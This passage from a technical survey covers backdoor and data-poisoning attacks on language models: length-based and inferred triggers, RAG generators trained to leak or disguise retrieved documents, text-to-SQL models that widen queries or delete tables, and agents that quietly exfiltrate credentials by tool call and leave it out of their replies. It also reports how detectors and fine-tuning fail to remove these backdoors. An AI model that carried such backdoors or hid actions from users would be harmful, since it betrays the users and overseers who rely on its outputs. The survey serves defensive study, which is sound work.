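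A style trigger depends on how a text is written, such as its sentence structure. Attackers apply it by rewriting the whole text, which leaves no odd word to find. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates earlier studies reported for such triggers, since a classifier may misread a rewritten sentence even if nobody has poisoned it. The paper proposed subtracting the attack's success rate on a clean model from its success rate on the poisoned one. If rewritten texts fool the poisoned model 95% of the time and a clean model 40% of the time, the backdoor accounts for only 55 percentage points.

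### Triggers that the model infers

The trigger for an inductive backdoor does not appear in any training example. The model infers the trigger from a pattern in the examples, so searching the training data for it would find nothing.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, used a situation as the trigger. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when it appeared to be working alone and code with a security flaw when it appeared to be one of several cooperating agents. The training prompts indicated the presence of other agents in nine ways, such as a note that another agent had delegated the task. The researchers then tested five kinds of clue that they had kept out of training, including messages between agents in a log file. The model inserted a flaw in 97.6% of these tests and in none of the tests where it appeared to be working alone.

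Words associated with multi-agent systems did not set off the backdoor when the prompt made clear that only one agent was involved. A promise that a person would review the code made almost no difference, as the model still inserted a flaw in 105 of 108 tests. The model had therefore learned something close to the general idea of working with other agents.

The variety of the training examples may have mattered. A second model, trained on only three kinds of clue, inserted a flaw in 18.5% of the tests with new clues. Its training set was also smaller, so Wang and Mannby could not tell whether variety or quantity explained the result. They also wrote the whole fine-tuning set themselves, and the prompts only described a multi-agent system instead of placing the model in one. The model recognized new instances of a situation it had seen in training, which is easier than inferring an entirely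 new condition.

Inference can also create unplanned triggers. Some developers try to contain an unwanted behaviour by training the model with a prompt that explicitly asks for it, then leaving the prompt out when the model is in use. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that other prompts could bring the behaviour back, including ones that shared keywords with the training prompt or stated its opposite. Clarke and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect. One of their models gave harmful or hostile answers 15.7% of the time with the original training prompt and 9.5% of the time with a similar prompt. An untrained model given the similar prompt did so 5.0% of the time.

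Models do not always generalise this way. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a citation of a technical standard as the trigger, with the expectation that the model would respond to any citation of the same form. Tests of 42 variations showed that the model had learned something narrower. Bouaziz and colleagues used secret prompts that were also absent from the training text, but they chose the prompts in advance and built the poison around them, so the model did not have to infer anything.

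Broad generalisation could help attackers, because they could activate a backdoor with wording that no defender has seen. It also makes the backdoor harder to control, since many inputs activate it and innocent users may enter one by accident.

### Input length as a trigger

Wen and colleagues' MetaBackdoor uses the length of the input as its trigger, rather than anything in the text itself. A transformer can detect length because of the way it keeps track of word order.

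A transformer processes the tokens in its context in parallel. Without extra information, it could not tell "the insurer paid the customer" from "the customer paid the insurer". Some models therefore add a different vector to each token depending on its position. Many current open models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $q$ and $k$ are the vectors of tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, and $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the attention between the two tokens depends on

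$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k$$

Only the distance $n - m$ remains on the right-hand side. Long inputs contain distances that short ones don't, so an input's length affects the model's calculations whatever its words are.

The attacker picks a length $\tau$, adds training examples that naturally have that length, and pairs them with the chosen output. $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the input $x$. The last two columns of the table give the attack success rate on a news-classification task when the training data also included 20 or 100 correctly labeled examples that met the length condition.

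| Variant | Condition | Best suited to | With 20 such examples | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $L(x) \ge \tau$ | Conversations that grow by themselves | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Band | $\tau_1 \le L(x) \le \tau_2$ | Inputs within a certain range | 98.1% | 86.7% |
| Exact | $L(x) = \tau$ | An attacker who writes the input | 96.9% | 78.1% |

The threshold variant is the most practical. It tolerates contradictory data best, and it still works if the attacker's estimate of how the company's software will count tokens is off by a few. All three variants worked more than 96% of the time on each of the four open models that Wen and colleagues tested, which had roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. The exact variant lowered one model's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 91.0%.

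With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, with a spread of about 8.5 percentage points. A clean model chose the attacker's category for about 25% of the same kind of inputs. The researchers normally used 300 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones. They call this a 10% poison rate because they divide by the number of clean examples only, so 90 examples would be 3%. The 90-example result is for misclassification, and leaking confidential information may require more poisoned examples.

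#### Testing what sets it off

Long inputs differ from short ones in many ways, so Wen and colleagues checked that the model was responding to position. They took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens, changing only the position number assigned to each token.

When 40 or 80 was added to every position number, the model chose the attacker's category 24.2% of the time, the same as with normal numbering and about what chance would give. This fits the equation above, since adding a constant doesn't change the distances between positions.

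Doubling every position number doubled the distances and raised the rate to 81.7%. Tripling the numbers raised it to 100%. A 30-token text then spans 87 positions and a 60-token text 177, so the model processed nearly all the texts as it would inputs above the threshold, even though their wording was unchanged.

The researchers also tested padding, the meaningless filler that software adds to make inputs equally long. They added 50 padding tokens to 50 real ones and masked the padding so that attention ignored it. The backdoor's activation rate stayed at 26.7% whether the padding came before or after the text, but the backdoor fired on every article with 100 real tokens. The trigger is therefore the spread of positions among the tokens that the model attends to, not the input's total length.

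A further test traced the signal for input length through the network. In a clean model, the signal weakened in the later layers, which mainly represent the news article's topic. In the backdoored model, a simple classifier could still separate long from short inputs perfectly at the final layer.

#### Copying out the system prompt

To make a model reveal its system prompt, the researchers paired ten common system prompts with long user queries and trained the model to answer by repeating the system prompt. They then tested it with realistic system prompts that were not in its training data. They counted a leak only if the output contained the exact system prompt.

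| Input length relative to the threshold | Exact leaks |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens below | 15% |
| 3 tokens below | 35% |
| 1 token below | 55% |
| 1 token above | 75% |
| 2 tokens above | 95% |
| 3 tokens above | 100% |

The model also copied most system prompts made of random characters. It could not have guessed or remembered these prompts, so it had learned to copy its current instructions.

The model leaks below the threshold because neighbouring positions look similar to it, so it learns length as a gradual quantity rather than a sharp cutoff. Wen and colleagues sharpened the boundary by adding clean examples just below the threshold, but the backdoor then worked less often above it. They also tried requiring both a rare token and a minimum length. At first the model relied too much on the token, which is easier to learn. Adding clean examples near the threshold again helped, making the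 backdoor depend on both conditions.

If a backdoor fires when an input exceeds a set length, the attacker must guess how long a company's inputs usually are. If the threshold is below the normal length, the model leaks on almost every request and someone soon notices. If it is far above, the backdoor may never fire.

#### Conversations that set it off by themselves

In the self-activating version, the model's input at each turn includes the earlier conversation, so it keeps growing. Once the input is longer than the threshold, the model adds a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker.

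| Length of conversation | Trials | Produced the tool call | Correct leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75% figure represents 24 conversations. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the real conversation, so they did not establish that the model copied the whole history. They also did not assume that software would carry out every tool call. They say the reliability of this proof of concept depends on the model, its settings, the tool interface and the kinds of conversation people have. But 700 tokens is only a few pages of chat, and many customer-service conversations would reach that length.

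#### After further training

A backdoor can survive when a company downloads a model and fine-tunes it for its own purposes. Wen and colleagues planted the prompt-leaking backdoor in a model using programming data, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so a company would have seen no sign of the backdoor in its results. Existing detectors mostly missed the length trigger, although a defender who knows about it can send the same request at several lengths and compare the answers.

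## Leaking retrieved documents and database records

A model in the input-length experiments learned to repeat its system prompt. Such a model can also learn to repeat anything else in its context, such as the internal documents that a RAG system retrieves. In models that turn an employee's question into a database query, a similar backdoor makes the query select more records than the employee asked for.

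### How a model leaks documents it has never seen

In a RAG system, the retriever searches the company's knowledge base and passes what it finds to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. The backdoor is in the generator. The attack takes five steps:

1. The attacker writes training examples that look like a generator's normal input, with several documents followed by a question. The documents can be public articles or invented text.
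2. The attacker adds the trigger to each question and gives the documents themselves as the correct answer.
3. The generator trains on these examples together with ordinary ones, in which a question without the trigger has a normal answer.
4. A company connects the generator to its own retriever and knowledge base.
5. The attacker asks the company's system a question that contains the trigger. The retriever fetches documents as usual, and the generator outputs them instead of an answer.

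If $R(q, K)$ stands for the documents that the retriever finds in the knowledge base $K$ for the question $q$, the backdoored generator behaves as follows:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{a normal answer} & \text{if } q \text{ has no trigger} \\ R(q, K) & \text{if } q \text{ has the trigger} \end{cases}$$

Each poisoned example contains different documents, so memorising one set would not help the model with the next. The simple rule that fits every example is to copy the documents in the context. This rule doesn't depend on what the documents say, so it also works on files that were not in the training data and that the attacker has never seen. The attacker doesn't need to access the company's knowledge base or know how its retriever works, but does need to query the finished system and read its replies, as a customer of a public chatbot can.

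The retriever limits how much each question can reveal. In the experiments below, it passed three documents to the generator at a time. An attacker would have to ask many questions to extract a whole knowledge base, and would have to guess which question would retrieve a particular file.

### Copied and reworded documents

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, were the first to extract documents from a RAG system with a backdoor. They assumed an attacker who can add a small share of poisoned examples to a fine-tuning dataset but cannot control the training. They fine-tuned three open models to answer medical questions, poisoning 5% of the data, and connected them to a knowledge base of 23.9 million research articles, plus textbooks and clinical guidelines.

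The team tested 500 questions from each of four medical datasets. An attack succeeded if the output reproduced at least one of the three retrieved documents. The team counted a document as reproduced if the output contained more than 95% of its named entities, such as organisations and dates. The table gives the success rates for word-for-word copying.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
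|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 98.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 94.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 89.8% |

MMLU has no training questions, so the team used it to test the models they had fine-tuned on MedMCQA. The backdoor worked about as well on these unfamiliar questions. The low figure for Llama on PubMedQA shows that a model can fail to learn the rule properly, even when two other models learned it from the same data.

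Peng and colleagues compared the backdoor with a prompt injection that told an unpoisoned model to repeat its context. Three versions of this request almost never worked on Gemma. On the fine-tuned Llama model, they worked between 9% and 50% of the time, depending on the wording and the dataset. On PubMedQA, one version worked 44.2% of the time, more often than the backdoor.

The backdoor also made the model more vulnerable to people who did not know the trigger. On MedMCQA, the three plain requests succeeded at most 1% of the time with the original Gemma model and 16% to 19% of the time with the backdoored one. Peng and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples strengthened the model's general tendency to repeat retrieved text. A company that asks a newly acquired model to repeat its context might therefore get a leak without the trigger, which would be a possible warning sign of a backdoor.

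The attack also worked when only 3% of the data was poisoned. The Llama model then leaked documents for 97.6% of the MedQA questions, and its accuracy on normal questions was 51.2%, compared with 52.8% for a clean model. At higher poison rates, its accuracy was slightly above the clean model's, which the team attributed to chance variation in training. When the company fine-tuned the model itself on a mixture of poisoned public data and its own documents, the attack still succeeded 90.9% of the time on average.

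In a second version, the poisoned examples had reworded documents as their answers, so the model learned to paraphrase what it leaked. This worked for 63.6% of questions on Gemma, but the standard was looser. A paraphrase counted as successful if it kept more than 61% of the named entities in the original, so it could omit more than a third of them. The team chose this threshold by having GPT-4 judge 100 samples.

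Peng and colleagues then tried two defences on Gemma. An instruction in the system prompt not to repeat the context lowered the success rate of word-for-word copying only from 97.0% to 94.6%. A filter that blocked any output sharing more than 95% of its entities with the retrieved text stopped all word-for-word copying, but 43.0% of paraphrase attacks still succeeded, down from 65.4%.

### Disguising the leak

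An attacker who uses these methods has to choose between accuracy and secrecy. Copies are complete but easy to detect, while paraphrases are harder to detect but may lose a telephone number or a line of code. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this trade-off by training the generator to output the retrieved documents in a disguised form. The output shares little visible text with the originals but keeps nearly all the information, which the attacker restores with another language model.

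They tested the attack on models of about 3 billion parameters from three families, using conversations between patients and doctors, emails from the energy company Enron, and Python code. For each kind of data, they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples, tested them on 2,000 others and put the rest in the knowledge base. They compared the restored text with the retrieved documents using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest common subsequence, as was the leakage score in the pretraining experiments. They counted a score above 0.5 as a successful leak.

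| Data | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | The same models without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 100% | 95% | 91% | 0% to 1% |
| Enron emails | 73% | 61% | 58% | 0% |
| Python code | 87% | 88% | 86% | 40% to 44% |

The success rate on code overstates the effect of the backdoor. A clean model asked to write a function often produces code similar to what it has just retrieved, and this alone pushed its score above 0.5 in over 40% of cases. The backdoor accounts for only 43 to 46 percentage points of the success rate.

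Text that scores above 0.5 can still contain mistakes. In one published example, a user asks for the dates of a golf tournament, and the retrieved email contains several people's email addresses and telephone numbers. The attacker recovers most of these details, but some of the addresses are misspelled. In a medical example, the instruction to take a drug "twice daily" comes back as "three daily". An attacker would learn a lot from such text but could not rely on every detail.

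The models' normal answers hardly changed. On scales from 0 to 1 that compare an answer with a reference answer, the backdoored models' scores differed from those of clean models by at most 0.02 for medical conversations and emails and 0.03 for code. For 80% to 86% of questions, the retriever found the same three documents with and without the trigger, an emoji at the end of the question.

The attack worked on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and on two newer versions of Qwen. After further fine-tuning on clean data, its success rate was still 89% to 100% for medical conversations and 54% to 86% for emails and code.

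#### Who could carry out this attack

Chen and colleagues poisoned 40% of all training examples by default, whereas Peng and colleagues had poisoned 5%. When Chen and colleagues varied the poison rate, success rose steeply until the rate reached somewhere between 20% and 40%, then rose only slightly. Very high rates damaged the models' normal answers.

Someone who contributes a few records to another firm's dataset could not reach such a share, and anyone who read the data would notice it. The study instead assumes that the attacker trains the model, for example as a developer who publishes it for download or a firm that sells customised models. RAGLeak gives reason to be careful about where a model comes from, but little evidence of how many poisoned examples an outside data supplier would need for a disguised leak.

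#### Which checks caught it

Chen and colleagues tested three existing detectors against their attack and the two methods from the 2024 study. The first compares the output with the retrieved documents and blocks the output if the ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.5. The second, SelfDefend, uses another copy of the model to check whether the incoming question is malicious. The third, CanaryRAG, puts random marker strings into the retrieved documents and checks the output for them. The table averages the published success rates over the nine combinations of model and data.

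| Detector | Word-for-word copy | Paraphrase | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 44% | 82% |
| Similarity to the documents | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SelfDefend | 80% | 42% | 80% |
| CanaryRAG | 3% | 13% | 79% |

The similarity detector's results are zeros because the test counted a copy or paraphrase as a successful leak only if it scored above 0.5, and the detector blocked everything above 0.5. Many paraphrases got through Peng and colleagues' filter, which used a stricter definition of a copy. The 0.5 threshold would also be impractical for a coding assistant, since it would block more than 40% of a clean model's normal answers.

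SelfDefend did little to stop any of the backdoors. It checks for malicious requests, and a normal question with one extra symbol doesn't look malicious. CanaryRAG caught most undisguised leaks but few disguised ones, presumably because the disguise also changed the marker strings.

Another check worked much better. It used a separate model to judge whether the response was a reasonable answer to the user's question. As the judge, GPT-5.5 caught every disguised leak, and copies of the small generators caught 94% to 100%. The check added about one second per answer and, with GPT-5.5, cost 0.8 to 1.5 cents. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary answers it would block by mistake. An attacker who expected this check might also train the generator to hide the disguised text inside a plausible answer, which would be harder to spot.

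### Queries that return too much

Many companies keep their records in databases that staff search with SQL, a language for specifying which tables to read and which conditions the records must meet. A text-to-SQL model turns a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. Its input is usually only the question and the database's schema, which lists the tables and columns. The database then runs the query and returns the matching records.

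A backdoor in this kind of model leaks data by making the model write a query whose conditions are too loose. The model never reads the data and outputs only the query, so a filter that searches its output for confidential text would find nothing.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, describe the effect in terms of sets. Let $S$ be the correct query, $S_p$ the altered one, and $d(\cdot)$ the records that a query returns. If the correct query uses the tables $T_1$ to $T_n$, then

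$$d(S) \subset d(S_p) \subseteq d(T_1, \dots, T_n)$$

The altered query returns everything the user asked for plus additional data, up to the entire contents of those tables. Because the correct records are among the results, a user who skims them may not notice anything wrong.

#### TrojanSQL

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built two backdoors of this kind in *TrojanSQL*. The first adds an alternative condition that nearly every record meets, which cancels the query's original restriction. The condition uses a column already in the query so that it looks natural. The second backdoor adds another query and combines the results of both. It can reach tables unrelated to the user's question, including those that hold names, passwords and contact details, or the database's own list of tables.

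The first backdoor uses rare tokens as its trigger. The second uses a fluent phrase, added to the question, that names the information the attacker wants. In both cases, the model learns to adapt the extra clause to whatever tables it is given, so the attacker doesn't need to know the company's database in advance.

The team fine-tuned six models on Spider, a public collection of questions and queries for many different databases, using about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all six. On ordinary questions, the share of queries that exactly matched the expected one fell by 0.4 percentage points on average and 1.7 at most. With only one poisoned example per 100 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 86.3% of the time on one of the models.

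On ordinary queries, that model's score for clauses that combine several queries did fall from 61.6 to 55.2 out of 100, probably because such clauses are rare in the clean data and the poisoned examples had a large influence on them. The drop didn't show in overall accuracy, but a company could have seen it by testing each type of clause separately.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the intended kind of clause, even if the rest of the query was wrong. The count does not show which records a real company's database would have released.

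#### ToxicSQL

For their own attack, ToxicSQL, Lin and colleagues assumed that an attacker fine-tunes a model and uploads it to a public site, where developers download it to save the cost of training. The trigger was either a computer command at the start of the question or unusual punctuation at the end. Both change the question less than several rare tokens do.

The backdoor can have four effects. Two remove the query's restrictions, either by making the database ignore the conditions or by adding a condition that is always true. A third slows the database down, which an attacker can use to tie it up or to work out hidden values from how long it takes to respond. The fourth adds a second command, which deleted a whole table in the experiments.

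The models had 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues define the poison rate as the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, and their default was 4.47% for three of the effects and 10% for the added command. The highest success rate was 85.8%. A poison rate of 0.44%, or about 31 poisoned examples to 7,000 clean ones, gave a success rate of 79.4%. A dishonest data supplier could more plausibly manage this than RAGLeak's 40%, although the models were small and the change to each query was simple.

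The numbers are lower than TrojanSQL's, but the studies used different models, triggers and poison rates, so the difference doesn't show which design is more dangerous.

#### Poisoned examples in the prompt

A company can also use a general language model without fine-tuning it, by putting a few sample questions and queries in the prompt. A dishonest service provider could poison those samples. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on Codex, an older OpenAI model for writing code, and it succeeded up to 89% of the time.

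The hidden rule here is in the context rather than the weights, so replacing the samples removes it. But the provider writes the prompt, and customers normally can't see that prompt.

### Misleading and empty charts

Some models turn a question into a chart by writing a query that selects the data and specifies how to draw them. In *VisPoison*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave such models three backdoors. One adds an always-true condition, much as TrojanSQL does, so that the chart includes data the user did not ask for. Another changes other types of chart to bar charts. The third adds a condition that practically no record meets, which leaves the chart empty.

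The success rates below come from models trained on about equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples.

| Model | Extra data | Wrong chart type | Empty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Vis | 75.3% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| Transformer | 80.4% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| ncNet | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| RGVisNet | 99.2% | 97.2% | 100% |

Accuracy on clean questions never fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. The attack remained effective when poisoned examples made up only 10% of the training set.

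The attacker sets off the data leak deliberately with rare tokens. The other two backdoors use the first word of the question as their trigger, so ordinary users set them off by accident. In the dataset, 5.9% of questions began with the word that triggers the wrong chart, and 0.009% began with the word that triggers an empty chart.

Charts of the wrong type show the correct numbers in an unsuitable form. In one example, a user asks for a scatter chart of employee numbers and salaries and gets a bar chart. This can hide a relationship between the two quantities, but the user can see that it isn't a scatter chart. A chart with extra data is potentially more misleading. If a manager asks for payments by one type of card and the chart includes all payments, it still looks like a normal answer.

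#### Detecting altered queries

Older defences against malicious SQL mostly check what a user types into a web form. They help little here because the user types an ordinary question and the model writes the harmful SQL. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried ONION, a detector that applies the word-deletion check for rare tokens to each question. At its best setting, it found 86% of the poisoned questions, but 41% of the questions it flagged were clean. It caught 96% of the poisoned questions with rare tokens and 74% to 81% of those with fluent phrases.

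Li and colleagues also had a language model check each finished query, along with the question, for signs of tampering. This stopped 77.1% of ToxicSQL's attacks and 64.9% of VisPoison's. They attribute the difference to VisPoison's use of columns from the original query, which makes its additions look more like something a user might want.

### Whose permissions apply

How much a widened query reveals depends on the account that runs it. Suppose a sales employee responsible for the North region asks for that region's sales last quarter. The correct query selects only the North's records, but the question happens to contain the trigger, so the model writes a query that selects the records for all four regions.

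The database may then apply its own limits. If $P(a)$ is the set of records that the account $a$ has permission to read, the database returns

$$d(S_p) \cap P(a)$$

The backdoor can enlarge $d(S_p)$ but does not affect $P(a)$, so the outcome depends on how the company has set up the connection.

| How the query runs | What the account can read | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Under the employee's own account | The North | The North |
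| Under the model's service account | All regions | All regions |
| Under the service account, with an instruction telling the model to respect regional limits | All regions | All regions |

A service account is a single login that the software uses for everyone, so the database can't identify which employee asked a question or apply that employee's access limits. Adding an instruction to the model's prompt doesn't solve the problem because the backdoored model would have to follow it. Making the service account read-only would prevent the table deletion in ToxicSQL, but it wouldn't stop the widened query, which only reads data.

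The same mistake can produce a wrong figure. Suppose sales were €4 million in the North and €15 million in all regions together, and the employee asks for the North's total. If the query runs under the service account, the employee gets €15 million, labelled as the North's sales. If it runs under the employee's own account, the total is still €4 million, because the database adds up only the records that the employee may read. A sales director with access to every region would get the wrong total under either account, although no confidential information would leak.

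Similarly, if a RAG system's retriever searches only the documents that the person asking has permission to open, the generator cannot copy any others. Chen and colleagues did not test RAGLeak with such access controls, so their success rates apply to systems in which the attacker's question can retrieve private files. The controls help less if an authorised employee triggers the backdoor and the model can send what it reads to someone else.

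## Leaking data through the tools an agent can use

An agent with a backdoor can send confidential data out of a company by itself, in an email, a web request or a search query. The attacks on RAG systems work only if the attacker asks the system a question and reads the reply. With an agent, the attacker only has to run the server that receives the data and doesn't need access to the company's system, because an employee or customer can set off the backdoor. The agent then leaks whatever that person's permissions allow it to read.

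A language model calls a tool by writing a short structured request, which contains the tool's name and the values it needs, such as a customer number. The software around the model, often called a harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write each step as

$$c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the context at step $k$, $a_k$ is the model's request, $o_k$ is the result, and $\oplus$ means adding text to the end. Because results enter the context, a web page or a database record can contain the trigger. The harness also runs a harmful request just as it runs a legitimate one, as long as the format is valid.

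### From the trigger to the finished task

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give an example from an online shop:

1. A customer asks the agent for help with an order and gives an email address.
2. The agent looks up the customer. The record that comes back contains the trigger, which looks like a routine notice.
3. The agent calls another tool, which sends the customer's name, address, order numbers and payment details to the attacker's server.
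4. The agent changes the order and confirms the change.

The customer gets what they asked for, so they have no reason to complain. The company's statistics show a completed task, and the leak appears only in the log of tool calls.

The leak stays hidden only if the agent's reply leaves it out. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* by fine-tuning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. With the trigger present, the models uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test conversations, nearly always alongside the tool call the user wanted. None of the replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave an unpoisoned model the same upload and its result, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it.

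Pallakonda and colleagues made each poisoned example by copying a clean conversation and inserting one extra tool call. They kept the original reply, which didn't mention the extra call. The models learned to write similar replies without being rewarded for leaving the call out.

### Three ways to poison an agent

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Paying people to produce traces is expensive, so many developers have a capable model, the teacher, carry out tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the results. Boisvert and colleagues, a team led by the research group of the software company ServiceNow, tested three points where an attacker could interfere.

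| Route | What the attacker controls | How the backdoor gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | Some examples in a fine-tuning dataset | The examples pair the trigger with a leak |
| Backdoored base model | A model that the developer downloads | The backdoor survives the developer's own fine-tuning |
| Poisoned environment | A web page or tool that the teacher uses | Hidden instructions make the teacher leak data, and the student learns from its traces |

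The team used two public benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to serve customers played by another language model. The main tests covered 115 retail tasks. In WebArena-Lite, an agent carries out 165 tasks on websites. The backdoor leaked customer details in τ-Bench and the user's goal in WebArena-Lite. An attack counted as successful if the agent made the harmful call with the attacker's address, so the success rates don't measure how complete or accurate the leaked data were.

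#### How many poisoned traces it takes

For the retail tasks, the team added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones. The poison rates below are the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones.

| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97% |

Twenty more examples turned an almost useless backdoor into a reliable one. The exact threshold may depend partly on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and found that near the threshold in their experiments, the backdoor could either succeed or fail. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

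The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between tasks. With 45,000 clean web examples, Boisvert and colleagues needed at least 225 poisoned ones for any attack to succeed, and 454 gave a 99.1% success rate. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, however few clean examples there were. As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

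Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When Pallakonda and colleagues used at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor made the upload in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 such models did. An attacker who uses more poisoned examples than clean ones therefore risks a model that leaks in ordinary use, where someone is likely to notice.

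Using a larger model gave no protection. Boisvert and colleagues trained four sizes of the same model family with 200 poisoned retail examples, a 5% poison rate when counted the same way.

| Parameters | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 14 billion | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52.3% | 99.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model also leaked data in 82% of tests on airline tasks, although its poisoned examples all came from retail. The smallest model leaked data in only 1% of them.

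A developer who looked at task completion could easily miss the attack, because fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's completion rate on retail tasks from 22.6% to 35.4%. Fine-tuning on clean data alone raised it to 41.7%. A developer who had a clean model for comparison might worry about the difference, but with so few test tasks it could be chance.

Leaking data suits this kind of attack because the agent can still complete the rest of its task. In another web experiment, the backdoor instead sent the agent to the attacker's website. This worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks.

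#### Why random triggers were harder to learn

Boisvert and colleagues normally used meaningful text as the web trigger, hidden in the part of a page that describes its content to screen readers. They compared this with a trigger made of random identifiers. At a poison rate of 5% (poisoned examples as a share of clean ones), a meaningful trigger of 100 tokens worked 98.2% of the time, while a random one of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but the model's task completion rate fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

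Their explanation is that random text lacks the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more examples to connect it with an action. Models easily learn a rare token as a trigger in a short sentence, where a single odd word stands out. The random string is less distinctive in the code of a web page, which is already full of identifiers that look much like it. The result comes from one setting, so it doesn't show that meaningful triggers are always easier to learn.

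#### Poisoned environments

In the third route, the attacker puts instructions in what the teacher reads instead of editing the training data directly. On the tool-use benchmark, the attacker controls one of the teacher's tools and adds the instructions to the text it returns. On the web, the instructions are in a part of the page that people can't see. The teacher follows them and leaks data, and the developer saves the trace as an example of good work.

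One language model read each web trace and wrote a goal that would explain the teacher's actions. Another scored whether the actions made sense for that goal, and the developer kept only traces with high scores. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples passed this filter, making up 2.3% of the 54,000 examples. The retail data contained 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000, or 5%.

Boisvert and colleagues showed the student the same injected instructions at test time. To check whether the attack was just prompt injection, which needs no poisoned training, they also tried the instructions on the student before fine-tuning.

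| Benchmark | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning on the poisoned traces |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena-Lite | 41% | 92% |

Poisoned traces thus made an unreliable prompt injection work almost every time. The table doesn't include a student fine-tuned on clean traces, so part of the rise could come from the student getting better at using tools. The test also left the instructions in place, so it doesn't show whether a harmless-looking trigger alone would have worked after this kind of poisoning. Such triggers did work when the team poisoned the traces directly.

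For a poisoned environment to work, the teacher must visit the altered page or use the altered tool during data collection, and the finished agent must encounter the same text later. Poisoning a popular website or a widely used tool would make both more likely. After existing guardrail models screened the traces, enough poisoned examples remained for the attack to work.

### Whether further training removes the backdoor

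A company that downloads a backdoored model will usually fine-tune it on its own data. To imitate this, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on up to 5,000 clean examples of tool use, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the web benchmark, it succeeded 100% of the time even after they retrained the model on the original dataset with every poisoned example removed.

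Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded the retail model with the 5% poison rate for completing tasks that did not contain the trigger. After three passes through the tasks, its completion rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The model never leaked data during this training because the trigger never appeared. A leak would not have been penalised anyway, since the reward depended only on whether the model finished the task.

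These backdoors were unusually strong, at least in the tests of clean fine-tuning, where the team had trained the starting models with poisoned examples equal to 50% of the number of clean examples for tool use and 25% for the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, BadAgent, an early agent backdoor from 2024, also generally kept a success rate above 90% after clean fine-tuning, but its main experiments used training data that was half poisoned.

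Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a very different result with agents that repair software. Their backdoor made the agent upload a credentials file when a certain comment appeared in the code. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning after that barely changed the rate.

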